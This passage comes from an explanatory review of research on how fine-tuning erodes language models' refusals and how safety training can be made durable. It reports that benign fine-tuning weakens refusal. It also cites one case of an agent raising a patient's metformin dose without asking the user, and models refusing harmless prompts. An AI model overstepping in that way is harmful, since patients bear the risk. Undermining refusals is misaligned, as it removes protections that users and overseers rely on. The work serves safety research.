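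In a stricter test for facts, the researchers took a network that had learned only random sequences, reset part of it, retrained it on 10% of the sequences, and measured its memory of the other 90%. As with the invented biographies, any memory of the sequences left out of retraining must have survived the reset. With a small set of sequences, 42% of that memory returned after a query-key reset, 35% after a value-output reset, and none after an MLP reset. The facts had been in the MLPs, but the network could not retrieve them until it had relearned how to use attention.

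Access was much harder to restore when the network stored more facts. With a set that filled three-quarters of the MLPs' capacity, 3% to 5% of the facts returned after an attention reset, and with a set as large as the one in the main experiment, about 2% did. The explanation for the main experiment therefore depends more on another result. When Peng and colleagues mixed 1% of the old sequences into the training on depth-first search, the share of old facts that survived rose from 19% to 76% with value-output training, but from 28% to 56% with MLP training. Repeating a few old sequences could preserve access to many stored facts, but was less able to protect the facts themselves from being overwritten.

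Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found independent evidence of the same division. They trained one-layer transformers on one set of random strings of ones and zeros, then on a second set until the networks had forgotten the first. They then put the old MLP weights back but kept the newer attention weights, which restored some recall of the first set without retraining. Recall rose above chance but was far from complete in many cases, as expected if the old memories also relied on the old attention weights.

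Palit and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning can hide facts without erasing them. These experiments link both hiding and erasure to particular parts of the network, at least for facts. It is less certain whether fine-tuning can hide skills in the same way. This seems likely for skills that draw on stored knowledge, but none of these experiments isolated a skill that was intact but inaccessible.

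### The same comparison in pretrained models

Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained Alibaba model with half a billion weights. They chose a weak model because stronger ones already do well on many of the tasks and would have had little left to learn. The three procedural tasks were predicting the output of a short program, turning a conversation into a correctly formatted request to a piece of software, and answering from a given passage even when it contradicted what the model had already learned. The declarative task was learning the answers to about 15,000 trivia questions.

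Attention again learned procedures best. Accuracy on the programming task was 29.4% after training the query-key weights and 21.1% after training the MLPs. The difference for facts was much larger than in the artificial network. The MLPs learned 92.2% of the trivia answers, compared with 1% for the query-key weights.

The programming task also caused some severe forgetting. The model still answered 67.2% of the factual questions it had originally got right after query-key training, 33.0% after value-output training and 6.8% after MLP training. Training all these parts together left 4.6%. MLP training caused more forgetting than value-output training, the reverse of the order in the artificial network. Peng and colleagues suggest that real programs and conversations contain bits of general knowledge, which would act as reminders and keep stored facts accessible.

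When the model learned new facts instead, training the MLPs left most of its procedural skill in place, which fits the pattern of amnesia better than any result from the artificial network. The exception was that the model became less likely to answer from a passage that contradicted its own knowledge, perhaps because the new facts had strengthened the competing answers. Of the study's tasks, this one most resembles a disposition because it tests which of two conflicting sources the model favours, while the other two test whether it can carry out an operation correctly.

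Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in a larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. When they trained only attention, the model learned 1% of the new facts and answered 93% of the test questions correctly. When they trained only the MLPs, it learned 94% and answered 78% correctly. A likely reason, according to *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), is that attention mainly routes information, while MLPs write associations into the vectors the model uses to predict its next token.

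Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset that had weakened refusals in the study by Cao and colleagues. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak when they trained every part of the model, but only 0.9 points when they trained attention alone. Attention-only fine-tuning may not protect an assistant's refusals as well as it protected these facts. If refusal resembles a procedure, it may be most vulnerable to changes in attention.

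The roles of attention and MLPs may also vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) disturbed the internal states of several models and checked which parts could restore a correct answer. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention mattered most in Qwen models. This is compatible with the training results, because the part that matters most for recalling a fact need not be the easiest place to write a new one. Still, both fine-tuning studies relied heavily on Qwen models, so their percentages may not hold for other model families.

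### Memorised passages and shared machinery

A network's memory may be better divided by how widely the model uses each component of its weights than by the line between facts and procedures. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, 2025) divides it this way, using curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights change in a given direction.

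A direction used to recite a single memorised passage has high curvature for that passage, since a small change to the weights along it ruins the recitation, but its curvature averaged over many texts is low. Suppose one such direction has a curvature of 100 for its passage and zero for 9,999 other texts, while a direction that supports grammar has a curvature of 1 for all 10,000. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1. Low average curvature therefore suggests that few texts depend on a direction, as with a memorised passage.

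Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it for each MLP weight matrix as

F ≈ G ⊗ A,

where A summarises the inputs to the matrix, G summarises the gradients at its output, and ⊗ combines every entry of one with every entry of the other. The main directions of A and G, taken in pairs, split the weight matrix into components, and the curvature of each is the product of two numbers, one from A and one from G. In three late layers of OLMo 2 7B, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

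The edited model could recite only 3.4% of a test set of passages that it had previously known almost perfectly. The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on tests of logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with the relevant text. It kept 74% to 86% on factual questions without a text and 66% to 74% on mathematics.

Mathematics did worse than factual recall, although arithmetic is ordinarily considered a procedure. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the last line, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares this to people's reliance on multiplication tables. The model remained about as accurate as before on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on company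 chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original. Frequent use may likewise explain what Lonni Sue Johnson retained.

This edit removes whatever the model uses least, so it spares widely used abilities almost by design. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can also move the weights in the steep directions that many abilities depend on. Mechanisms shared by many abilities could therefore survive the removal of rare memories and still be vulnerable to ordinary training.

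None of these studies tested a refusal or a value, and the models trained part by part were small. Merullo and colleagues' curvature method averages over general training text, in which assistants presumably seldom refuse harmful requests. By that measure, the weights behind refusal could look like the weights behind a memorised passage, even if the model used them for every harmful request.

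## What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusal

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions and then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca instruction dataset, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that practice at being helpful might have made them less cautious.

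### A wrapper around older abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning seldom changes a model's underlying abilities and usually just adds a small adjustment on top of them, which they call a wrapper. If refusal is a wrapper, a model that refuses to plan a robbery still has the ability to plan one, and later training on an unrelated task might remove the refusal by accident.

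They tested the idea on small networks whose abilities they could check exactly. One network learned to count letters in a string, training almost entirely on the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The network seems to have solved these by counting a's and adding one, because it did well only on strings with the extra b. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. The researchers could still recover the number of a's from the network's internal states with a linear probe. These results were clearest when the fine-tuning used a low learning rate.

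When the researchers trained the network to count a's again, it reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had only ever learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Networks with more practice on b's before fine-tuning recovered the ability to count a's in only 100 to 1,000 steps.

The same team trained small language models to write children's stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop using twists. They then taught the models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen one. At the start of this last stage, one fine-tuned model and the control each put twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model did so in 56% and the control in 31%, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as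 few as 16 stories. Even so, this is better evidence of a surviving ability than the quick return of Llama's refusals after ten examples, because that test had no control.

The case for wrappers is weaker for refusal. Jain and colleagues revived old abilities by removing neurons or retraining networks on their original task, whereas a company typically fine-tunes an assistant on something unrelated to harm. A model that refuses less after such training may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them as well but act on the difference less often. Either change could produce the same refusal rate.

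### Which data weaken refusal

Cao and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between these two possibilities. They used eight assistants from five model families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each assistant with LoRA on five benign datasets, with three random seeds per dataset, which gave 120 versions. Full fine-tuning of two assistants on three of the datasets gave another 18. They counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

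Three instruction datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and the programming set Code-Alpaca, caused nearly all the damage. The figures for these three exclude one of the eight assistants, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Among LoRA versions of the other seven, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. Harmful compliance rose by a median of 22, 22 and 15 points respectively. Training on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K or the medical exam questions in MedQA usually changed compliance by only a few points. But GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, so a dataset that is safe for one assistant may not be safe for another.

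The form of the examples may explain much of this pattern. Alpaca pairs direct requests with helpful answers, and harmful requests are often direct too. Training on such examples could make a model more likely to answer any direct request helpfully, much as new facts pushed all the old ones towards one list of answers in the experiments by Palit and colleagues. That would not explain what happened to OLMo, however, and Cao and colleagues leave the cause open.

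Removing the most suspicious examples helps only partly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those from training on harmful answers. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least similar examples raised harmful compliance from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. The examples that another method ranked safest raised it to 66.7%.

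The random seed used in fine-tuning also affects how often a model refuses. In the study by Cao and colleagues, versions of the same assistant trained on the same data differed in their rate of compliance with harmful requests by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26. After training on Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 34%, 44% or 58% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A company that tests one version and then repeats the training can't assume that the new version is equally safe.

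Instruction data can remove other dispositions too. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Originally it completed this reasoning for 249 of 288 harmful requests. After training on the instruction datasets, it completed its reasoning in at most 50 of 676 answers to harmful and harmless requests. This habit was less durable than habits are in amnesic patients, but the training examples contradicted it directly by going straight to the answer, whereas they contained nothing about how to treat harmful requests.

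### Two places to read a request

A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds short markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Cao and colleagues applied their probes at the last token of the request, where the model has the user's whole message available, and at the last token of the template, where it computes the first token of its answer.

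The choice of positions follows *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied cases where a model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. In these cases, the model's internal states at the end of the request clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

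Cao and colleagues used two measures of how well a probe works. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a probe that ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the researchers also measured the distance between the two groups:

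d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary within each group. If the scores follow bell curves and d′ falls from 8 to 3, AUROC falls only from almost exactly 1 to 0.98. The main results are for retention, which is d′ in the fine-tuned version divided by d′ in the original assistant. Retention is 1 if nothing has changed, and in this example it would be 0.375.

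The researchers fitted each probe to the original assistant, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then tested it on 288 new requests of each kind. At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, and AUROC never fell below 0.9987. At the end of the template, median retention was 0.38 where refusal had weakened and 0.87 where it had held.

The table compares this result with several checks. "Weakened" and "held" refer to what happened to refusal, and every figure is a median retention.

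| Probe or test | End of request, weakened | End of request, held | End of template, weakened | End of template, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe, kept unchanged | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe fitted to each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Unchanged probe, matched safe and unsafe prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Unchanged probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
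| Unchanged probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

A newly fitted probe recovered only some of the separation at the end of the template, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information there and partly reduced it. The loss was much smaller on matched prompts, which suggests that the size of the main effect depends on the choice of requests.

At the end of the template, the scores of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless requests, which did not move. Where refusal had weakened, the gap between the two averages shrank to a median of 53% of its original size, and the scores became 1.3 times as spread out. A threshold set on the original assistant missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the end of the template, but at most 3% at the end of the request.

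Training on Alpaca changed Llama's scores for individual requests by very different amounts. On a scale where 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the original average for harmful ones, the score for a request about tools for collecting email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model supplied a list. The score for a request about stealing personal information stayed close to 1, and the model still refused. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model declined with a warning instead of its standard refusal. Measured at the end of the request instead, all three scores rose slightly after training.

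Scores taken before fine-tuning were poor predictors of which requests a fine-tuned assistant would accept. Their AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.68 across assistants, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for scores taken after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't mainly affect borderline requests, and it means a company can't easily tell from the original assistant which refusals it will lose.

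In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the end of the template had dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, and it finished at 0.45. Harmful compliance rose more gradually, by 9 points at step 25, 18 at step 50 and 22 by the end. In seven of the eight assistants, every run that ended with weakened refusal had lower retention at step 25 than every run that did not. Engineers could use retention at step 25 as an early warning, provided they compare versions of the same assistant, since the same retention can accompany different levels of compliance in different assistants.

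### Recognising harm without refusing

After fine-tuning, these assistants still contained the information that a request was harmful, but they were less likely to refuse it. This is roughly the reverse of amnesia, in which a patient can perform a task without remembering the lessons. The comparison holds only if a fine-tuned assistant still uses the information about harm, and a probe can't establish whether it does.

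A probe for whether a request was long or short also kept nearly all of its separation at the end of the request. The harmfulness distinction may have survived there only because fine-tuning preserved many distinctions between requests, including ones that safety training never taught. At the end of the template, the length probe lost separation even where refusal held, so part of the change there seems to accompany fine-tuning of any kind.

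Recognition also seems less reliable on unfamiliar requests. Even before fine-tuning, the probe at the end of the request, at its original threshold, flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources. The probe at the end of the template flagged 97% to 99% of them, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless prompts written to look harmful. This second probe therefore seems to track the assistant's inclination to refuse more closely than whether a request is harmful.

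There is better evidence that the original assistants use the signal. Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's internal states in the direction associated with harmfulness changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at "No". The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model classifies a request as harmful. It also barely changed after fine-tuning on harmful data. Cao and colleagues did not run such a test on their fine-tuned versions, so the signal may have lost some of its influence in them.

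To find the point at which compliance overtakes refusal, Guo and colleagues gave a Llama model extra safety training, fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, and converted its internal states at each layer into scores for the next token. The scores for tokens that typically begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for tokens that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that the tendency to refuse was still present but was overridden by a stronger tendency to comply.

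They also copied the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal, and they conclude that computation in the final layer causes the change in behaviour. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because after the final layer a model only converts its state into token scores, so copying that state is almost the same as copying the first token of the answer. In five of the eight assistants that Cao and colleagues studied, the change was already visible halfway through the layers, so the cause probably lies before the final layer.

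Guo and colleagues could also restore refusal easily. After training on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%, but there was no comparison model, so the model may have learned refusal anew rather than recovered it. In their other test, they did no retraining and instead made each answer begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry". This cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in a Llama model with 256 examples of extra safety training, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one with about 10,000. The larger effect in the second model suggests that some of its heavier safety training survived, though perhaps only as a link between apologies and refusals. Such formulaic refusals may also help to explain why refusal is fragile.

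### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Cao and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on one other assistant, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and full fine-tuning again did more damage than LoRA, as it had in Llama. Qwen's harmful compliance rate was 3% before fine-tuning. After training on the three instruction datasets, it rose to 23–34% with LoRA and 41–71% with full fine-tuning.

The LoRA recipe adjusted only the attention layers, so changes to attention are enough to weaken refusal. This fits the idea that refusal resembles a procedure, since attention learned procedures best in the experiments by Peng and colleagues. But it does not show that refusal is stored in attention. Full fine-tuning also changed the MLPs and did more harm, and the MLPs' output lost the most separation at the end of the template. The two methods also used different learning rates, which could account for some of the difference.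 Qi and colleagues had found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

LoRA's advantage also depends on the amount of training data. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples and found harmful compliance of 75.4% with full fine-tuning but only 2.4% with LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the figures were 71.2% and 44.8%. For this model, LoRA seems to have delayed the damage more than prevented it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was less affected, reaching only 9.1% after LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

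Full fine-tuning also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues emphasise how much more refusal suffers than other abilities, but after 5,000 examples the fully fine-tuned model was close to guessing on MMLU, so it had lost far more than its refusals. Their LoRA results are better evidence that refusal is especially fragile. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama still scored 65.3% on MMLU but complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

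### Training order and uneven losses

Refusal may be fragile partly because safety training usually comes before a customer's fine-tuning, and later training might weaken whatever the model learned earlier. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, using the base version of Llama-2 7B. They paired three tests of science and common sense with three safety tasks. In ToxiGen the model judges whether a statement about a social group is toxic, in BBQ it answers questions that invite stereotypes, and in SaFeRDialogues it responds to criticism of something offensive it has written. For each pair, they trained models on the two tasks in both orders and measured how much accuracy on the earlier task fell.

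Performance fell more on the safety task than on the other task in all nine pairs. When the model learned BBQ and then a set of school science questions, its accuracy on BBQ fell by 43 points. When it learned them in the opposite order, its accuracy on the science questions fell by one point. Training order therefore doesn't fully explain the loss on safety tasks.

Some of the differences are smaller than they look. On a common-sense test made up of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, the model's score fell from 61% to 52% after training on ToxiGen. It lost most of what it had learned, even though the drop was only nine points. Its ToxiGen score started at 91%, so it could fall much further. None of the safety tasks measured refusal, because Ung and colleagues chose a base model to keep refusals from interfering with the results. Their experiment shows that safety-related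 skills can be easy to disrupt, but it is only indirect evidence about a disposition to decline requests.

They attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss. The loss was markedly steeper after training on ToxiGen or BBQ than after training on the science or common-sense tests, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting across the six tasks, though six are few for such a conclusion. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made the loss on refusals flatter by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, yet full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples still undid that training. But their measure of steepness shrinks when a model becomes confident in its refusals, so a low value may reflect confidence more than protection from fine-tuning.

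A company that checks only the overall refusal rate could also easily miss larger losses of protection for particular social groups or types of harm. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the loss for one social group minus the overall loss. It reached 10 points on ToxiGen, where the loss was largest for statements about Muslims after all three later tasks. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were consistently among the worst affected. Qi and colleagues saw similar unevenness across types of harm. In both of their models, protection weakened more consistently for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories.

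*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training an assistant on one task after another increased harmful compliance in every sequence without added safeguards, by an average of 27.7 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 16.6 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Task order affected the size of the increase, but training on programming tasks alone also weakened safety. Some of the original behaviour was not worth keeping, since before this training Llama refused 72.4% of harmless prompts written to look harmful and Mistral complied with 52.1% of harmful requests.

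Safety training can survive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept most of their safety gains. The agents never learned to be both safe and helpful, regardless of the order of training, although the data contained examples of how to do so. The safety they kept therefore probably limited their helpfulness.

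## Why some safety training lasts and how to protect it

Chat assistants often become less likely to refuse harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, yet some tool-using agents kept most of their safety gains. One possible reason is that the agents had learned to work out what could go wrong with a particular task and how to avoid it, whereas developers usually teach chat assistants to decline with a short apology.

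### Stock refusals and grounded answers

Refusals tend to be very uniform. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two assistants 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

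The researchers propose that such refusals are fragile because they are outliers among the things a model would normally write. They identify outliers with two measures. Self-BLEU compares each answer in a set with the others and measures how many short word sequences they share, so a high score means that the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

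perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ).

Zhang and colleagues calculate the perplexity of a safety-trained model's answers under the original model to see how far they depart from what the original would write. Perplexity is higher when the original model gives the text a lower probability, and it would be 4 if every token had a probability of one quarter. Llama-3-8B's answers had a perplexity of about 38 after training on stock refusals and about 4 after training on safe answers grounded in the request.

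If a stock refusal is an outlier, a model should learn it much as it learns any other fixed sentence. The researchers trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, with a fluent but unrelated sentence, or with a safe answer written for each request. Within about 100 steps, the models reproduced both fixed sentences almost perfectly, even for harmful requests outside the training data. They never reproduced the individual answers as closely, but no model could predict the exact wording of answers that change with each request.

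The gradients are more informative. For one batch of four harmful requests, the team measured how strongly training on each kind of answer would change the weights that turn Llama-3-8B's final internal state into words. The gradient's length was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary sentence, 26.2 for a fixed explanation and 7.3 for grounded answers. The gradients for fixed refusals and grounded answers were also almost perpendicular, so a training step towards one would do little to teach the other. However, the test did not control for answer length, and long answers contain many easily predicted words, which may explain some of the difference.

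To find out which kinds of answers last, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They paired the harmful instructions with stock refusals, with the usual answers of an instruction-tuned version of the same model, or with grounded answers. To get the grounded answers, they told the instruction-tuned model to "Analyze how and why this instruction is harmful" and respond accordingly. The instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models tended to give stock refusals instead, so the researchers first weakened their safety training with 100 harmful examples and suppressed an internal direction associated with refusal. This cut the share of Llama's answers that opened with a conventional refusal from 94% to 0.2%.

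They then fine-tuned every model on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that received a harmful answer before and after this fine-tuning. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Trained on stock refusals | Trained on usual answers | Trained on grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 47% → 64% | 29% → 59% |
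| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 18% → 73% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 38% → 69% | 35% → 61% |

Grounded answers gave the best final result in all three models. They left Mistral-7B with a harmful-answer rate of 70% rather than 87%, which is a real improvement, but the rate had started at 11%, so the model still lost most of its safety. Much of the advantage existed before the fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, Qwen's rate rose by 30 points if it had been trained on grounded answers and by 26 if it had been trained on stock refusals, so grounded answers made Qwen safer but didn't make its safety more durable. Llama was the only model that clearly kept more of its safety training with grounded answers. Training on the instruction-tuned models' usual answers worked nearly as well as training on grounded ones for Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that a small set of fixed sentences is the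 worst choice.

A second test, in which the team fine-tuned the Llama versions on school mathematics instead, gives stronger evidence of durability. The version with grounded answers kept about half of its refusals (68% before, 34% after), while the version with stock refusals kept about a quarter (61% before, 16% after). Grounded answers did not make the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. In the first round of tests, however, the grounded version gave highly specific harmful content slightly more often, in 5.2% of answers compared with 4.0% for stock refusals, although it did better by a looser standard.

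Perplexity predicts durability only roughly. Within each combination of model and dataset, its correlation with the later loss of safety was between 0.49 and 0.67, but it fell to 0.28 when the researchers pooled the results. Below a perplexity of about 3, lowering it further did not bring a proportional gain in durability. If a model keeps a behaviour better when it already writes that way, that is also a reason to include examples of safe behaviour in pretraining.

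These results fit poorly with the comparison with amnesia, which predicts that habits should last. A stock refusal is about as close to a habit as a model's answer can be, since it is the same response to every request of a certain kind, yet it lasted less well than answers that depend on understanding the request. But people acquire habits slowly, whereas the models learned their fixed sentences in about 100 steps. Stock refusals may therefore be as rigid as habits but lack the long practice that makes habits durable.

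### Agents that act carefully

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Benjamin Plaut studied risks that an agent often can't avoid by refusing. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient without saying how much. In another, the agent has to free as much disk space as possible, presumably without deleting important files. In a third, a user wants firefighters sent to a burning building, and refusing might be the most dangerous response.

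Plaut tested four assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Their developers had already given them safety training, but all four tended to act at the first opportunity. On the metformin task, Qwen found a record of 1,000 mg twice a day and raised the dose to 1,500 mg without asking the user. It scored 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After Plaut's own safety training, Qwen asked the user for the new dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

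Since the original models had little safety to lose on these tasks, Plaut trained them first for safety and then for helpfulness. Both stages used LoRA and DPO. Each DPO pair consisted of two attempts at the same task, drawn from the attempts of 27 language models, and the preferred attempt was the safer or more helpful one, depending on the stage. Plaut tested the trained models on tasks he had left out of training, with a different language model as judge.

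He measured how much of the safety training lasted as

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

Suppose a model scores 1.4 for safety after helpfulness training only, 2.4 after safety training only, and 2.2 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is (2.2 − 1.4) / (2.4 − 1.4), or 80%. A persistence of zero would mean the helpfulness training had erased the whole gain.

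Average persistence was 84%, with individual results between 64% and 105%. Figures above 100% probably reflect noise. When Plaut trained for helpfulness first, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training.

The training that made safety last also made the models less helpful. Across all the training schemes, models that gained more in safety tended to lose more in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for both goals at once gave a result on the same line. This combined training used far fewer examples than the others, which may explain why the models did not learn to do both, for instance by looking up the missing information and then completing the task.

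Plaut suggests that safety may have lasted because it overlaps with helpfulness. Checking a patient's record before changing a dose prevents mistakes and also helps complete the task. If so, the gradients for helpfulness would seldom oppose those for safety, and later training would do little damage to safety. But a large overlap should also have let both scores rise together, and they moved in opposite directions.

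Another possible reason is that DPO anchors a model to an earlier version of itself. It rewards the model for preferring the better answer more strongly than the earlier version did, and it limits how far the model departs from that version. During helpfulness training, the anchor was the safety-trained model. Plaut argues that anchoring cannot explain the result, because safety training used an equally strong anchor and changed the models much more. Anchoring also fails to explain why safety outlasted helpfulness. His argument rules out anchoring as the whole explanation, but anchoring may still have limited the loss. A customer who fine-tunes an assistant on example answers usually has no such anchor.

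Using DPO for safety training is not enough to make it last. Zhang and colleagues also used DPO, and their Mistral model then gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, that rose to 75%, or to 71% when the preferred answers in the safety training were more natural.

The helpfulness training may have been too weak to undo much. Plaut considers this unlikely but has not ruled it out, and his detailed scores give some reason to suspect it. At the looser of two anchor settings, helpfulness training alone raised the average helpfulness of three models by only about 0.1 points and lowered Llama's by 0.3, while safety training alone raised safety by 0.8 to 1.3 points. When helpfulness training followed safety training, it added just 0.1 to 0.3 points, even though there was plenty of room for improvement.

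Careful action could still be more durable than refusal, because asking for a missing dose depends on the details of the task, just as a grounded answer depends on the details of the request. But Plaut had no comparison group that learned to refuse, so his study shows that this kind of safety can last but doesn't show why.

### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's assistant can't change its original safety training, but it can change the fine-tuning. Researchers in continual learning, who study how networks can learn one task after another, have developed several ways to do this. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as the earlier task and the customer's data as the later one.

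The simplest protection is replay, which mixes some of the earlier training data into the new data. Dark experience replay, or DER, instead stores the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it keeps the model close to those scores by minimising

L = L_user + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where L_user is the loss on the customer's data, f(x) is the model's current scores for a stored safety example, z is the safe model's scores for the same example, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Matching the scores gives the model more information than the text of a refusal, because it includes how likely the safe model considered every alternative.

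Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no safety examples during fine-tuning. It adds a penalty for changing important weights:

L = L_user + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after safety training, and Fᵢ is its importance. *Act on What You See* (2026), which uses EWC to preserve a robot's social behaviour while teaching it to stop for hazards, calculates Fᵢ as the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. A weight that strongly affects the earlier behaviour therefore becomes expensive to change.

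For the single unit with weights of (1, 0), the importances are 1 and 0, so the penalty is (λ/2)(θ₁ − 1)². Training on task B then ends at (1, −0.75), the weights that solve both tasks. In a large network, however, EWC estimates each weight's importance separately and may miss weights that matter only in combination.

Gradient projection changes the direction of each training step. If the customer's gradient g and the safety gradient s have a negative dot product, a step that helps the customer's task will increase the safety loss. The method then replaces g with

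g′ = g − ((g·s) / ‖s‖²) s.

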